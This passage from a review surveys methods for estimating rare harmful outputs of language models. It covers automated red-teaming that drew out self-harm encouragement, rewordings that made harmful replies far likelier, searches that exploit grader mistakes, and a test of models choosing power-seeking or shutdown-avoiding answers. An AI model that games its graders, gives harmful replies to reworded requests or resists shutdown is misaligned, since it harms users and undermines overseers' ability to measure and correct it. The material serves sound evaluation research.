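The loss penalizes underestimating the risk more than overestimating it. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both search methods did better than random sampling. The gradient method did best on the smaller models, and the Metropolis–Hastings method did best on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

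The searches also did better than quadratic logit decomposition, a method that doesn't need to find a failing text. It splits the model's internal state on each text into two parts and combines parts from different texts, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model scrambled its input with a secure code, nobody could find a text that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would still give an estimate of that output's probability.

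A follow-up study shows that this concern matters even for small models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that for the rarest tokens, the searches often found no successful text and gave an estimate of zero. A zero estimate makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu point out that an evaluator in a real deployment wouldn't have the true rates.

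Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a probability of one in a million is the product of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts from the model's internal states on ordinary texts, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and repeats. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and about equal on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate.

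None of this transfers directly to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton drew every token independently, so they could compute a text's natural probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Nobody can do that for a real user's message. They suggest using a separate language model to define the distribution of inputs, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) takes that approach. The resulting estimate applies to text generated by the separate model, which may differ from deployment traffic most in the rare requests, the ones that matter here. The one-token outputs that Wu and Hilton studied are also much simpler than a harmful answer or series of actions.

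### Searching for failures when nobody knows their frequency

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searches for failures in much larger models. In its 2025 work *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, it used reinforcement learning to train language models to write realistic prompts that draw out a behaviour described in plain words. The targets were open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. *3b1b Talent*, a page on the partners of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, summarises the work.

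Training of this kind is difficult when the behaviour is rare, because nearly every prompt fails and the prompt writer has nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore guided the search with what it calls the propensity bound, a calculated lower bound on how often and how strongly the target model's replies show the behaviour. The search found models encouraging self-harm in reply to prompts that seemed ordinary.

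Transluce has since published a catalogue of such failures, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which groups more than 175,000 transcripts from six recent open models into over 1,300 patterns. The researchers used one search that gradually changes prompts using access to the model's internals, and another that generates and tests prompts in bulk. A grader model then checked each reply against a list of yes-or-no questions.

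People had to correct the grader over several rounds, because automated searches tend to find the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. An early version of the self-harm grader, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. Any method that oversamples failures can have this problem, because a grader that is accurate on random traffic can be much less accurate on prompts that a search selected because the grader scored them highly.

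Many of the prompts would get a low risk score. One model encouraged self-harm when a user asked for a ritual to mark a friendship, another made a sexual advance in reply to a question about cleaning tiles, and a third answered an English ethics question in Russian. A stratified sample would put such prompts in the ordinary stratum, where the evaluator grades only a tiny fraction.

Chowdhury and colleagues also generated many replies for each pattern to measure how often the behaviour occurs. These rates, which are values of f(x) in the sum Σ p(x) × f(x), range from about 1% to nearly every reply. The catalogue contains no estimate of p(x), so it can't show whether users would see a given failure every hour or never. The same limitation applies to methods that estimate very small values of f(x) for a fixed prompt, such as the one Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Estimating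 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

An evaluator with access to traffic could supply the missing factor by treating each pattern as a stratum. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient starting point because it searches for categories of user query instead of single prompts. The categories are meant to be broad enough to occur in real use but narrow enough to cause failures reliably. The evaluator could count how many real messages fit a category, then replay a random selection of them to estimate its failure rate. The failure rate on the search's own prompts would probably be too high an estimate, since the search kept those prompts because they caused failures.

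### The precedent in testing automated cars

Engineers who test automated cars have used oversampling and correction more successfully. Serious crashes are so rare that a test car could drive for years without one. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. They removed the uneventful moments from records of ordinary driving so that training concentrated on the few that affect safety. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while software added the simulated traffic around it.

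Feng and colleagues used importance weights to correct for the extra danger, as Wu and Hilton did for their searches. Feng's team reports that its method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic and did not bias the estimated crash rate.

Language-model traffic lacks several of the conditions that make this possible. Road data shows how often drivers choose each of the few manoeuvres available at a given moment, but there is no comparable table of probabilities for what a user might type. A search for crashes can use distance and speed to measure how close two cars came to colliding, and so move towards more dangerous cases, but most harmless replies give no sign of how close the model came to a harmful one. Crashes are also easy to recognise, while graders can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Finally, other drivers rarely try to make an automated car crash,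 but some users keep looking for wordings that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, so the natural frequencies can change soon after anyone measures them.

A developer with records of its own traffic can use stratified sampling without knowing the probability of each text. It needs only the share of recorded messages in each stratum, which it can count. OpenAI has such records, but Williams and colleagues only suggest this approach for future work, so their published forecasts don't test it. It isn't clear whether any other developer has published a corrected estimate from its own traffic.

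## Forecasting the worst inputs from a smaller sample

Stratified sampling needs real dangerous messages, and a developer may have very few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast how bad the worst inputs will be from a small sample that may contain no failures. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

An evaluator who sees one acceptable reply can't tell whether the prompt would fail once in 20 replies or once in a trillion. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply shows the behaviour in question. If the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, the evaluator can extrapolate to the much larger number of prompts in deployment.

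### How the forecast works

The method forecasts three kinds of risk for a deployment of n prompts:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if the model replies once to each prompt.

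Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

In the steps below, p is a prompt's elicitation probability, which was f(x) in the sum for the deployment failure rate.

1. Measure p for each of the m prompts in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative.
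3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The usual estimate for the i-th highest score is that a share S = i/(m + 1) of all prompts would score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
5. Set S to 1/n, since the highest of n prompts is roughly a one-in-n event, and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert it back to a probability with p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

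(The paper prints the formula in step 5 with the wrong sign on b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, once the score is high, each further increase of a fixed size divides the share of prompts above it by about the same factor, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this score by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They had to test whether the line would be straight, because the analogy doesn't prove it.

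### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator measures 999 prompts. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. The estimated shares for these two prompts are 10/1,000 and 1/1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the eight points between them lie on the line that joins them.

The score rises from −2.626 to −2.220 as S falls from 1/100 to 1/1,000. The line therefore has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52, and each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by about 0.405, which is the same as multiplying −ln p by two thirds.

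| Number of prompts | Score | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.626 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.220 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.815 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.409 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.004 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

No prompt in the evaluation set would fail more than once in 10,000 replies, on average. But the forecast is that a deployment of a million prompts will include one that fails about once in 15 replies.

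The same line can be used to estimate the behaviour frequency. A 50% chance of failure corresponds to a score of 0.367, and an estimated one in 2.4 billion prompts scores above that.

Small differences in the data can change the forecast a lot. If the ten points had risen to only 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 3,000, which is 50 times lower.

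### Tests on 2024 models

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers divided these into small evaluation sets and large "deployment" sets, made a forecast from each small set and checked it against the matching large set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

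Measuring each elicitation probability by sampling replies would have taken a lot of compute. In most tests, the researchers instead used the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. This underestimates the danger, because the model could word the same information in many other ways.

The forecasts of worst-query risk used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasting method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, was compared with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

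| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecast was clearly better and less likely to give false reassurance, but it was often badly wrong.

Its errors were also very uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If that figure and the mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. An evaluator can't tell in advance which forecasts will be off by more than one order of magnitude.

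Increasing the evaluation set from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the mean error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude but hardly improved the log-normal fit. The results for the largest deployments rest on less data, because 100,000 prompts allow only one deployment set of 50,000 or more per substance.

The paper's headline result is that 86% of misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true risk when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, repeats the figure, but neither document says which of the three risks it measures. It is probably worst-query risk, since no other misuse test used 90,000 prompts. However, the detailed results for that test give 72% and don't mention evaluation sets of 900. Both figures could be correct if the 72% includes the less accurate forecasts from as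 few as 100 prompts. The 72% is the better figure to rely on because the paper says what it measures.

The method had a bigger advantage on behaviour frequency, with a mean error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error to about 0.4, so much of it came from chance differences between sets, which a developer with only one set can't average out. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts had a mean error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

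A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each reply contained a key piece of the harmful information. The forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47. But the elicitation probabilities were much higher than in the main test, so they had less room to rise, since a probability of 20% can't rise by more than a factor of five.

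The method also worked on a less adversarial task, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The method's mean error in forecasting the highest probability of the misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation set makes the misaligned answer the likelier one, and on those questions the method's advantage was smaller, with a mean error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

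In all of these experiments, one automated procedure generated both the evaluation and deployment prompts, and no deployment was more than about 1,000 times larger than its evaluation set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extending the line 1,000 times further.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer replies

The forecast depends on the accuracy of its elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one takes many replies. Angell and colleagues show how much testers can miss with only a few replies. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They first took the single reply each model produces to a request when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 replies to every request.

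| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful replies may be grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, it will flag at least one in a set of 10,000 about 63% of the time. But the same grader flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo. Unless it makes many more mistakes on Llama's writing, most of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B should be real.

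The experiment took more than three million replies per model. To reduce that number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over the model's replies. (In the previous section, importance sampling changed which inputs the evaluator tested. Here the prompt stays the same.) They draw k replies from a second, more failure-prone version of the model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

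estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [P(reply | original model) / P(reply | failure-prone model)] × h(reply)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise.

As an invented example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the failure-prone version does so once in five. A sample of 500 replies from the original would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time, while 500 replies from the failure-prone version would contain about 100. If each of those 100 is 2,000 times less likely under the original, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

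This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each. The reduction was largest where the bad replies were rarest.

The smallest estimates are hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary replies usually contain no examples of a failure rarer than 1 in 10,000. When Angell and colleagues compared the two methods, they left out requests with no harmful replies in the ordinary sample, so their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 is untested. An estimate will usually be too low if the original model can fail in a way that the second version rarely does. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial models.

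A later method may need even fewer replies. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* reports that, on a small Qwen model, its method matched ordinary sampling on a classification test with up to 30 times fewer replies, and also beat importance sampling. The test used AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks cases, but an extreme-value forecast also needs accurate probabilities.

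Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests the same use for its own method. Better estimates would remove one source of error, but the evaluator would still need the right prompts.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

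Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked them by sampling new replies. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. An evaluation set can therefore cover the right topics and still give the wrong probabilities of harmful replies if users word their requests differently.

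The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%, with good results. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

This was a much easier test than forecasting a deployment. The split was random, so nearly all the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests the researchers had already measured. The formula also can't extrapolate, because F(τ) is 1 above the highest value in the evaluation set, which makes the predicted chance zero. The straight-line method was designed to make predictions above that value.

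### When the dangerous kind of input is missing

Both papers assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only a change in the number of prompts, and they warn that users may adapt to a new model.

In the earlier invented example, suppose one deployment prompt in 50,000 uses a new trick that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A random sample of 999 prompts will contain no examples of the trick about 98% of the time. The ten highest scores and the line will then be the same as before, and so will the forecast that the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts is about 1 in 60. But those 100,000 prompts will probably include the trick at least once, which would make the true figure 90%, or 54 times the forecast. No analysis of the sample could reveal the problem, because the evaluator would get the same data if the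 trick didn't exist.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this with a password game. The model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. Samples of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, whereas deployments of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecasts were too low. They designed the game to produce this result. In another version, they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, which made the squared error about 4.5 times larger.

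Their most worrying result comes from real prompts, WildChat messages labelled toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the evaluation set.

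The evaluation and deployment prompts in that example were a random split of the same collection, so they matched as well as a random sample can. The forecast could still fail if the small sample missed a rare kind of prompt by chance, or if the highest scores didn't follow a straight line. If they rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low. The contrast with Jones and colleagues' test, where 34% of forecasts were too low, suggests that prompts written by a single procedure are easier to extrapolate from than real ones.

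An evaluator also can't rule out the problem by showing that the evaluation set resembles deployment traffic overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be extremely close by two standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Those measures depend mostly on common inputs, so they barely reflect the one input in a billion that may determine the worst case.

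Their solution is to train the model so that its worst scores fall where the forecast predicts. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic WildChat prompts. But the training needs large samples of the kinds of prompts the model will receive in deployment, so it can't help with kinds of attacks that nobody has collected examples of.

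The source of the prompts can also change an estimate substantially, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* found when measuring how often models give extremely long or repetitive replies.

Combining extrapolation with stratified sampling might work better. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 real dangerous messages and knows that one message in 100,000 is dangerous. A billion messages would then include about 10,000 dangerous ones, so the evaluator could fit the line to the 1,000 and extend it only tenfold. With the line from the invented example, the forecast for the highest elicitation probability would be 1 in 460. But this requires a representative sample of dangerous messages and an accurate estimate of their share of traffic. If the true share were one in 10,000, a billion messages would include 100,000 dangerous ones, and the forecast should have been 1 in 60.
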